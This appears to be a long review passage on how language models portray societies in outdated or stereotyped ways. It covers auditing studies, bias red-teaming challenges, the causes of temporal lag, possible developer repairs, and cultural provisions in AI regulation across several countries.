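For their other test, Qadri and colleagues had the original PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Three raters coded each description for nine themes, including culture, the economy, history and social problems, and the majority's coding was used. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, while nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. Raters found culture in only 21% of the descriptions of African cities. That is low, given that one of the five prompts was explicitly about the city's culture and could have produced 20% on its own.

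The raters did their coding in December 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current models. All the raters were recruited in India and may not have known much about Luanda or Bogotá. But the coding method is simple enough to reuse with newer models and local raters.

### Patterns that a single story can't show

A model that keeps making its Jewish characters bankers is repeating an old stereotype, even though there is nothing wrong with one story about a Jewish banker. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, searched for such patterns in about 650,000 short stories by 23 models in ten languages.

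Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest. Three other models then extracted the character's age, job, education and so on from each story. The researchers measured how much a fixed characteristic $a$ raised the frequency of another characteristic $b$:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

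If 4% of all characters worked in finance but 12% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept associations with a lift of at least 2 that were unlikely to be due to chance, which left 1,580. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate how harmful these were, and counted an association as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

About 15% of the associations were harmful by this standard, and every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful ones. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with financial jobs, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. More capable models did no better. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias, so a model can recognize stereotypes in questions and still write them.

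About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. An audit in English alone would miss many problems that users of other languages encounter. The British raters probably missed some too, because they wouldn't recognize every prejudice that matters in India or Ukraine. Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts as minimums.

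An auditor could use the same kind of count to look for outdated descriptions. Suppose 30% of the adult women in a model's stories about a country have jobs. Labour statistics would show when, if ever, that was the real figure. Fiction doesn't have to match statistics, so a gap of a few points would mean little. But if hundreds of stories set in the present resemble the labour market of 1990, the model is probably giving readers an outdated picture of the country.

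### What residents look for

A fixed list of characteristics can leave out the prejudices that matter most locally. To address this, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked residents first. They ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists from nine Asia-Pacific countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, drew up a taxonomy of bias and then tested four models.

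The specialists started from the categories in BBQ, which reflect American concerns, and chose three priorities for each country. They chose gender, geography and social class in five of the nine countries each. Indian participants added caste, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants chose age, but explained that prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young.

During the challenge, participants acted as ordinary users and flagged answers they considered biased. Trained annotators decided which flags to accept. The table shows the share they accepted.

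| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47% | 70% |
| Geography or national identity | 49% | 65% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 56% | 64% |
| Social class | 46% | 66% |
| Concerns specific to one country | 44% | 77% |
| All flagged answers | 49% of 829 | 67% of 1,380 |

A single prompt had been enough in 86% of the accepted cases. A later online round with 308 participants added Tamil, bringing the total to ten languages including English. Annotators accepted 1,887 of the 3,104 answers flagged in that round.

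These percentages don't measure how often the models are biased, because nobody counted the answers that participants didn't flag. The difference between English and the regional languages is also hard to interpret. IMDA warns that participants' language skills affected it. Staff affiliated with IMDA assessed the English answers, while an annotator from each country assessed the others, so some of the gap could come from one group judging more strictly.

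Tests that local people write can find problems that imported ones miss. For *JUBAKU* (2026), Japanese annotators wrote dialogues about local stereotypes, such as those attached to regional dialects. Nine Japanese models chose the unbiased response only 23% of the time, compared with 91% for people, although the models did better on three tests adapted from English. The annotators wrote the dialogues to make models fail, so the 23% figure does not estimate everyday performance.

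### Adding time to the coding sheet

The studies by Qadri, Le Jeune, Fernandez de Landa and IMDA mostly concern places and groups, and none of them checks which year a text seems to describe. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports a related tendency in GPT-4o-mini, but a story that favours stability can be set in any period. To find outdated descriptions, a coding sheet needs at least three more codes:

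- *outdated practice given as current*, when the text presents something as normal that has become uncommon
- *change left out*, when the text implies that things have always been this way
- *one generation speaking for all*, when the views of one age group stand for everybody's.

Suppose a teacher asks for a short text about family life today in some country, and the model writes this invented passage:

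> Family comes first in the valley. At sixteen a girl leaves school to learn how to run a household, and her parents start looking for a husband. "This is how we have always done it," says Mrs Daro, who is 71. Everyone here feels the same.

Suppose also that 35% of the country's girls finished secondary school in 2001 and 81% did in 2021. Over the same period, the share of new marriages in which the parents chose the spouse fell from 62% to 24%. In the latest survey, 70% of people over 60 and 22% of those under 30 think parents should choose.

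| Words in the passage | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "a girl leaves school"; "her parents start looking for a husband" | Outdated practice given as current | Most girls now finish school, and parents choose in 24% of new marriages |
| "This is how we have always done it" | Change left out | Both practices have declined sharply since 2001, and nothing in the passage corrects Mrs Daro |
| "Everyone here feels the same" | One generation speaking for all | Most people under 30 disagree with her |

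The judge should first write down when the text is set. If the teacher had asked about 1990, perhaps none of these codes would apply. Mrs Daro may express her view, because old people do say such things. The code applies only because the text treats her view as fact.

The valley passage is harder to judge because life in a remote valley may differ from the national average, so the national figures don't prove the passage wrong. A judge who knows the region could settle this, or mark the passage as doubtful. The auditor should also check where the other texts are set. If 90 out of 100 texts about a mostly urban country take place in villages, the model is giving a misleading picture of the country even if each village is described believably.

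A better version might say that Mrs Daro's parents chose her husband, while her granddaughter finished school and chose her own, as most young women now do. But a traditional grandmother with a modern granddaughter would become a cliché too if every text about the country featured them.

Detecting temporal flattening requires comparing texts. An auditor could ask the model for the same story set in 2001 and in 2021, remove the dates, and have residents guess which is set later. If they are right only about half the time, the model has probably portrayed the society as unchanged.

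The auditor should also remove props such as smartphones, which would reveal the answer. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) describes a similar problem with places, which it calls *templated localization*, where a model inserts local names and objects into a plot that could happen anywhere. A model could update a story just as superficially by giving its characters new phones and leaving their values unchanged.

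### Who should judge

Ordinary residents notice things that don't appear in reference works. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers marked mistakes in 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story placed a Bangladeshi character in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although many Indonesians associate jasmine with funerals.

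Residents are less reliable when they judge what other people think. The young Saudi men who underestimated each other's support for working women might have accepted a false description of Saudi opinion. So judges need the survey figures when they code statements about what most people believe, or a specialist should check those statements separately.

Specialists can tell a recent change from an old one and provide evidence for it. But they are usually educated city-dwellers, and may be as unfamiliar with village life as a foreigner is. The *JuICE* judges, recruited mostly through universities, were also younger and better educated than the general population of their societies.

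Members of a diaspora are often easier to recruit, and they may notice stereotypes that foreigners apply to their country. But their knowledge of daily life there may date from when they left, and outdated knowledge is the error that the time codes should detect. *JuICE* required judges to have spent at least half their lives in the country. For the time codes, a requirement that they have lived there recently would make more sense.

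Using another model as the judge is the cheapest option, but models are poor at finding mistakes. The best model in *JuICE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the mistakes that people had confirmed, and 46% of the problems it flagged matched one of them. Some of the others may also have been real mistakes, because the human judges didn't find everything. The six best models did worst on missing context, finding only 19% to 31% of those mistakes, so they might be especially bad at noticing that a text has left out a change. A model that portrays a country in an outdated way is also unlikely to flag the same portrayal in another model's text.

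Models are more useful for simple sorting. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used one to extract country names, and it was right in 98% of the cases they checked. An auditor could have a model select passages about marriage or work and have people judge them. People should also read a random sample of the passages the model didn't select.

### When judges disagree

Two judges can agree most of the time simply because mistakes are rare. Suppose each marks ten out of 100 passages as outdated, and they have five of these in common. They agree on 90 passages, which sounds good, but two judges who marked ten passages each at random would agree on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

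$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44$$

When people sorted the *JuICE* mistakes into types, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). A model's kappa with people on the same task was 0.56, so it classified mistakes that someone else had already found almost as well as a second person did.

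If agreement is low, the auditor should ask the judges for their reasons, because the remedy depends on why they disagree. If they interpret "outdated" differently, the auditor should define it more clearly in the coding sheet and have them start again. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether most girls finish school, the auditor can look it up. If they agree on the facts but not on whether a description is insulting, there may be no single right answer.

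Researchers often filter out such disagreements or avoid collecting them. *JuICE* kept a mistake only if every human judge who checked it agreed, which avoids false alarms but discards objections that only some people would raise. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited all their raters in one country, partly because they expected people from different cultures to give conflicting ratings.

In an audit of representational harm, those objections may matter most. Suppose eight of ten judges find a story harmless, and the two who object are the only members of the minority it describes. A majority vote would clear the story. The auditor should report the two groups' ratings separately and recruit enough members of the minority to see whether others share the objection. The time codes need the same approach with age groups, because Mrs Daro and her granddaughter would probably disagree about whether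 the passage is out of date.

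## Why models fall behind, and what developers can do about it

When residents find that a model's stories portray their country much as it was in 1990, the developer still has to find out why. The training text may be old, or the model may have recent information but not use it in its answers, in which case newer text would change little. No published study seems to have traced an outdated picture of a society's values to its cause. The explanations in this table rely on evidence from related problems, such as outdated facts and answers that vary too little, so each is at least partly conjecture.

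| Possible cause | Evidence | Test that would identify it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text older than the stated cutoff | Demonstrated for encyclopedia articles, conjecture for values | Find which dated version of a text the model predicts best | Train on recent text with dates attached |
| Less text about some societies | Plausible, but not the whole explanation | Add text about one society, retrain, and see whether errors shrink only there | Collect more text by and about that society |
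| Surveys and commentary that appear years late | Conjecture | Compare the lag on topics with yearly polls and topics with rare surveys | Supply current results with the question |
| Later training that narrows answers | Demonstrated for simulated respondents, conjecture for lag | Test the same model before and after each stage of training | Ask for percentages, or change the later training |
| Information that the model has but doesn't use | Demonstrated for facts, conjecture for values | Fine-tune on a few dated questions and see whether answers to others improve | Better prompts, or fine-tuning to a target year |

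### Old text behind a recent cutoff

A model's stated *cutoff* is the date of its newest training text, but most of the text may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a text that a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the words better.

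The model RedPajamas best matched Wikipedia as it was in about 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many old pages in new web crawls and to filters that remove duplicates but miss copies with small differences. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned old articles from copies elsewhere. Developers can avoid the problem, because three models whose training data included one copy of Wikipedia three times matched that copy's date exactly.

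This test needs a model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead asks models about dated events and looks for the point where their answers get worse. Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024, after which its refusals rose sharply. But a test of events shows only how recent a model's newest information is. A model could correctly name the winner of a 2024 election and still describe marriage as it was in 2010.

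Even with an accurate cutoff, a model can lag behind because it learns from many years of text at once. Suppose attitudes in a country change steadily and a model averages what it has read. With equal amounts of text from each of the past 20 years, it would be ten years behind. If the amount of text doubled every five years, it would be about six years behind. The lag would grow if newer texts relied on older data, as when a book from 2024 cites a survey from 2018. Daryani and colleagues measured similar lags of 4.5 to 7.0 years, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because random errors account for part of those lags. Models can also learn which statements belong to which period instead of averaging them.

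A larger model won't necessarily be more up to date. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. On articles from those two years, the first model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, and the gap widened with time. The first model had trouble with terms such as "MeToo", which came with a change in public attitudes. A smaller model trained on recent text could outperform a model 60% larger trained only on older text.

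### More text about some societies than others

A model probably has poorer information about a society that appears less often in its training text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Daryani and colleagues' study made some of their largest errors about East Asia, where text is plentiful.

Developing a model in a country doesn't guarantee that it will represent that country's people accurately either. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had three small models answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, of different ages, sexes and levels of education. They asked only how important God is in these people's lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did worst on the Chinese. It mostly answered 7 or 8, while the real Chinese average was 2.8.

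Liu and colleagues also doubt that the amount of text is enough to predict how well a model matches public opinion, because DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well. This is weaker evidence, because a model that gives middling answers will match any population whose opinions are close to the world average.

The content of training text may matter more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which a model tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms outperformed one tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. A developer who buys a large collection of Thai text should therefore check how much of it Thais wrote about their own society and how much is translated advertising.

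### Later training that narrows the answers

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people like. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested how this further training affects the amount of disagreement in a model's answers. Models received short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries and predicted their answers. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the real ones.

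For Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was 1.22 before further training and 0.59 after its first stage, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Before that stage, the ratio was almost the same for five Western countries (1.21) and seven others (1.22). Afterwards it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. So this regional gap came from the further training, at least in this model. Qwen models had hardly any gap.

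Some of the original spread was probably error, because a ratio of 1.22 means more disagreement than real people showed. Still, the later training worsened the match with real response distributions, raising the average distance from 0.52 to 0.71. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that such training can also narrow the range of countries a model writes about.

Narrower answers could make a society look static if the model gives the same safe answer for every year. GPT-4o predicted that every respondent in every country would say a man is "never" justified in beating his wife. Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A model that always predicts "never" can't represent a change in Kenyan opinion, whatever its training text contains. Nobody seems to have tested whether later training causes temporal flattening, but Ziaei's method could easily include a second survey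 year.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The clearest evidence that models don't always use what they have learned concerns facts. *Set the Clock* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022. This worked better than stating the year in the prompt, even though the fine-tuned model's prompts contained no date. The model had apparently already learned many of the newer facts but tended to give older ones.

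It is unclear whether the same is true of values. Naming a recent year barely changes a model's estimates, which could mean that the model lacks the information or that the prompt fails to bring it out. In Saha and colleagues' data, naming an older year helped a little where opinion had changed most, so the models had some information about the past that their default answers left out.

Claude's estimates for the six countries that reversed direction are another hint. At the survey wave where the countries reversed, Claude's estimates turned by a median of 128°, fairly close to the real 155°, while the other models' estimates turned by 37° to 58°. Claude may have had information about when these countries turned, but its estimates for most of them moved only a short distance, and short steps can point in almost any direction by chance.

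### Naming the country and using its language

Cultural prompting takes almost no effort and has the best evidence. In Daryani and colleagues' tests, naming the country cut the distance between the model's answers and the latest survey by more than 60%. Liu and colleagues compared it with two additions: asking in the local language, and showing the model five real survey results for other questions from the same country. In this table, 1 is a perfect match with the survey.

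| Prompt | China, eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |
| English, country and five results | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |
| Local language, country and five results | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.922 |

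Most of GPT-5's improvement came from naming the country. Using the local language added little, though it helped the older models more. Across eight models and ten countries, switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they tested a single older model.

Cultural prompting can also make a model's output worse. In Tao and colleagues' study, it moved GPT-4o's answers much further from Finnish values, and telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can produce a caricature. For most products, it is safer to instruct the model to describe people in that country, though neither instruction will correct outdated information about them.

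### Supplying current survey results

The five results in Liu and colleagues' prompts concerned other questions, so the model had to generalize from them. For GPT-5 in English, including the results improved the match with China by less than 0.01 and worsened the match with Germany, so adding a few loosely related statistics is not a reliable fix.

A model should be able to use a relevant result much more easily when the result is in the prompt. In *retrieval*, software searches a database or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. Lazaridou and colleagues' old model shows why this can work without retraining. When a new word first appeared in an article, the model's perplexity was 695. When the word appeared again, perplexity was 76 if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could see, and 2,719 if it was not.

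No published test seems to have measured whether retrieving surveys makes models describe changing societies better. It will probably help with direct questions about opinion, but there are three foreseeable problems. The latest survey may itself be old, so the database should store the year and exact question with each result. A search engine may return an old article that looks current. And a request for a story about family life doesn't look like a request for statistics, so the software may never search for the marriage figures that would have corrected the description of Mrs Daro's valley.

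The main difficulties are upkeep and permission. Neither Daryani and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues redistribute the original survey files, because of the terms of use. A company should check those terms before it puts the data into a product.

### Training on dated text

Saha and colleagues suggest training on text from different periods and teaching models to predict how opinion changes, but they haven't tested either idea. Lazaridou and colleagues tested an early form of updating, in which a model kept learning from new articles as it processed them. Its perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but on all words it fell only from 22.5 to 22.2. An average over all text can therefore hide how much an update helped, or whether it helped at all.

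Retraining a large model on new text is expensive, and only companies with access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) can do it. Fine-tuning to a target year is cheaper, but it could make temporal flattening worse. If a model learns to answer every question as of 2026, its estimates for 2000 may move towards the 2026 values. Developers should therefore use training examples that cover several years, specify the year each one describes, and test the model on old years as well as new ones.

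### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning on survey data can take little computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five groups that the Polish model Bielik-11B described worst, all of them American, and trained it on 1,180 examples of how these groups answer survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and the model's error in estimating how important God is to these groups fell by 16.8%.

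But the five worst groups after training were all elderly Chinese, and none of them had been among the worst before. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training had redistributed the error. The result covers only one question, but it is a good reason to test the groups that a repair doesn't target, because an overall average could have hidden the problem.

Training on survey data can also teach a model to stereotype. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B on 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and the model's answers matched the real response distributions more closely. But the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times the real spread overall. For Nigeria the figure was 0.11, because the model gave nearly the same answers for 660 people who disagreed with one another.

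The accuracy score rewards this narrowing. Someone who always guessed the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time but show no disagreement within any country. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a short description can't capture every reason people differ. But Ziaei estimates that even an ideal guesser would keep a ratio of about 0.31, so the model discarded variation among Nigerians that could be predicted from their descriptions.

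Ziaei tried several ways to restore the disagreement:

- More randomness in the choice of words had almost no effect.
- A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, received rewards for answers that many real respondents had given. Its ratio fell from about 0.7 to 0.21, because the best strategy was always to give the most common answer.
- Sending 5% of the questions to a different model, which had no survey training, raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62. Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

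Training on the full distribution of survey answers is a more promising approach. Bielik's training examples contained only each group's most common answer, so the model could not learn from them about disagreement within the group. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning a model to estimate how answers vary with people's backgrounds. The method can use a small set of responses to a new question, which might let a developer update a model before a full survey wave is available.

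### Answers with a date and a range of opinion

A model could also state the date and the range of opinion in its answers, as in the better answer about Saudi men. The closest experiment is again Ziaei's. When GPT-4o first stated a distribution for the question on wife-beating and then drew answers from it, the missing disagreement returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. That drop in accuracy matters to someone who wants to predict individuals' answers, but not to a reader who sees the percentages.

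The date given for a figure should come from a survey that the software has supplied. A model whose estimates barely respond to the year in the prompt can't be relied on to date its own information, and a false date would make an old figure more convincing. Percentages would be out of place in a bedtime story, where the writer can instead show disagreement through characters who want different things.

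### Repairs that improve only the score

A developer could fine-tune a model on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map so that its answers place almost every country correctly, yet the lesson plans and stories it writes might not change at all. The developer should therefore keep some questions and writing tasks out of the training, and have people compare the model's texts from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which is which.

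*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides the best evidence that cultural training can improve what models write. It tested several models on 1,500 prompts about cultural practices and counted answers that contained stereotypes, were too cautious, applied norms from the wrong context, or presented a diverse culture as uniform. Two models with cultural fine-tuning made at least one of these errors in 36.4% and 41.2% of their answers, compared with 49.6% to 57.9% for the five other models. Training took about five hours on four graphics processors.

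However, these were different models, so the figures don't show what fine-tuning would do to any one of them. The prompts were all in English, just over half were about festivals, and other models did the judging. None of the tests concerned change over time. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, scored slightly higher overall than the better of the two culturally tuned models, which suggests that using a stronger general model may work as well as cultural fine-tuning.

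Corrections can also overshoot. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study of CV screening in which newer models had begun to favour groups that older ones had disadvantaged. A developer told that a model makes countries look too traditional might push every description towards liberal values. Most of the models Daryani and colleagues tested already leaned liberal, so this would make them worse. It would also misrepresent any country that had become more conservative.

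### Where to start with limited means

Unless a law or a contract demands a particular repair first, a small developer should begin with the cheapest:

1. Choose a few countries and topics that matter to the product's users, and test them with survey questions from at least two years and with ordinary writing tasks. Without this, there is no way to tell whether a repair has worked.
2. Change the standing instructions. The model should describe the country the user means, mention disagreement and recent change, and avoid words like "always" unless it has evidence. Test this in the users' own languages.
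3. Run the same tests on other available models. In Daryani and colleagues' study, the most accurate model's average error was about a third smaller than the least accurate one's, and switching may cost less than retraining.
4. Add a small database of dated survey results for topics where a wrong answer could hurt someone, such as women's employment or the safety of minorities.
5. Fine-tune only if clear errors remain. Use full response distributions from several years, and check the groups and years that the training didn't target.
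6. Leave new training text until last. A developer who builds on another company's model can't change that text anyway, but can ask the supplier for evidence of its effective cutoff.

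## What rules on cultural awareness could demand, and what they demand now

Few governments require developers to make any of these repairs. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 68,000 pieces of information on AI policy in 135 countries and found policies on cultural and linguistic diversity in 47, about a third. Most of these policies promote diversity in general terms and don't require the people who build or use AI to do anything specific.

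Few countries require developers to train on diverse data or to make their systems adaptable to different cultures. Even fewer require assessments of how AI affects minority languages, or give people a way to seek redress when a system misrepresents their culture. Governments have been more willing to fund projects than to make rules, and 52 countries have initiatives such as local-language models and datasets.

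The figure of 47 probably overstates how many countries have rules about describing societies. The Index counts culture and language together, so a plan to fund speech recognition in a minority language can qualify. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) matches this measure to the culture chapter of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, encourages governments to examine how AI affects languages and forms of expression. It isn't binding, so a company whose model gives an outdated picture of a society wouldn't breach it.

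The Index's data end on 30 September 2025. Since then, a Chinese testing standard has taken effect, the United States has told federal agencies to write political neutrality into AI contracts, AI companies have made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, and the European Union has begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. None of these measures creates a general duty to describe societies accurately, though some come close in particular settings.

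### Promoting a national culture

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) includes "cultural preservation and contextualization" among its eight guiding principles. Under this principle, AI systems should reflect Kenyan values, promote the country's heritage and suit local needs. The strategy also presents local-language models as a way to widen access to AI while preserving Kenya's languages, and calls for training data that reflect its population, environment and economy.

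The principles guide how the government carries out its own strategy, so a foreign company wouldn't breach them if its chatbot described Kenya as it was in 1990. Better local data could make such errors less common. But a duty to preserve heritage could encourage them, because a chatbot that describes weddings as grandparents remember them may help preserve heritage while misleading someone who asks how Kenyans marry today.

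### Assessing effects and consulting communities

The New Zealand Government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* is guidance for public servants who use generative AI. It recommends that agencies consider the possible effects on Māori and whether any Māori data are sensitive. It suggests regular engagement with iwi (Māori tribes) and, "where sensible", shared decisions. It also warns staff about stereotypes when they produce content about Māori, Pacific peoples or other ethnic communities. Adams and colleagues report that the guidance "mandates" such steps, but its wording is "we recommend" and "we suggest".

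The New Zealand Government's *Bias, discrimination, fairness, equity and GenAI* is a little firmer. It says agencies need processes to ensure AI outputs don't worsen cultural inequalities. An agency that published an outdated account of Māori family life would be ignoring good advice, but probably not breaking a rule.

Consultation could still catch the error, because Māori readers would probably notice it. But it is hard to get agencies to consult when nobody checks whether they do. New Zealand also has a toolkit for assessing the impact of algorithms, but *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery* reports that no agency has published a completed assessment and attributes this to the lack of enforcement.

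### Documenting models and managing risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements depend on how people use a system. It classes many systems for hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. The data behind a high-risk system must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its use, as far as the system's purpose requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*.

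Suppose a hiring tool for Polish employers, trained on records from the 1990s, treats a mother's return to work as unusual. The tool could well breach the provision, because how Polish mothers behave today is part of the setting, even though the provision doesn't mention the age of data. A developer can still use old data, since a combination of data sets can meet the requirement. A chatbot that gives tourists the same outdated picture of Polish mothers would normally fall outside the provision.

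These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

Suppliers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These include documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to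 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Suppliers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission confirmed three weeks later that it was adequate, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. But Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that the code gives priority to "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the combined effect of many biased answers. Any harm from an outdated picture of a society comes from many unremarkable answers, so a supplier could probably comply with the code even if its model described Turkey as it was in 2001. The summary of training data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it can't show which years the model draws on most.

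A cultural rule could also set too strict a standard, as early drafts of the Act did. Those drafts required the data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No data set could have met that requirement, so lawmakers later added "to the best extent possible".

### Testing in local languages and settings

Singapore has gone further than most countries in testing models for cultural bias, but it did so through a public research project, not a legal requirement. Its red-teaming challenge had no pass mark or penalties, and participants could easily have accepted an outdated description if it didn't offend them. The government is also spending 70 million Singapore dollars on models better suited to Southeast Asia, according to Adams and colleagues.

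In February 2026, leading AI companies and Indian developers made two voluntary commitments at a summit in New Delhi. One is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. This commitment concerns whether companies test their models rather than what the tests find, so a company whose model gives an outdated picture of India wouldn't breach it.

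The value of such a commitment depends on how it is tested. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't enough for a model to speak a language well. A health test for models, translated from English into an Indian language, may leave out the questions that Indians have about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in the West. They want local experts to help design the tests, outsiders to run some of them, and companies to publish detailed results. Some companies already give outside researchers access, but they choose the researchers themselves.

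### Conforming to official values

China tells developers which values their models should express. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". These companies must also take steps to prevent discrimination and make their models' answers more accurate.

A 2024 testing document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Companies need at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's culture, customs, ethnic groups and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

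A model with an outdated picture of Chinese family life could probably pass the tests. The duty to improve accuracy might apply in principle, but the tests check for forbidden content and unnecessary refusals, and don't compare answers with surveys. An accurate answer that reports politically unwelcome opinions is more likely to cause trouble than an outdated one.

### Ideological neutrality

In July 2025, the US president signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The models must put historical accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideology. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write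 these principles into their contracts.

The truthfulness principle comes closest to a duty of accurate description. If a government analyst asks what Turks think about religion in politics and the model presents figures from 2001 as current, the answer is false. The analyst's agency would have grounds to complain, though a single wrong answer might not show a breach of contract.

The neutrality principle could make developers hesitate to correct a Western skew, because the correction might look like a diversity measure. But reporting what Turks believe isn't a partisan judgement. Developers can defend the correction well if they based it on a survey rather than on a feeling that the model had become more inclusive.

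### What developers promise about their own models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could accept and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view by default and give a fair account of significant opposing views. OpenAI revises the document often, so the current text may differ.

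A model that portrays a changing society as static goes against the spirit of both documents. But neither includes a test for this, and users can't enforce either document.

### The case for a binding duty

Supporters of binding rules fear that AI will gradually erase cultural differences. In an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), suggestions from an AI writing assistant drew Indian users' writing towards Western styles, even though the users had the final say over the text. The paper also argues that people might eventually come to see their own culture as inferior, but this is only a prediction.

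Daryani, Sourati and Dehghani have similar worries in *The Homogenizing Engine* (2026). Their review of earlier studies concludes that models tend to reflect people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male, according to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. They make three proposals:

- train models on material from more languages, regions and traditions
- bring in diverse examples, communities and specialists such as anthropologists during later training
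- have reviewers judge answers by several cultural standards instead of a single Western one.

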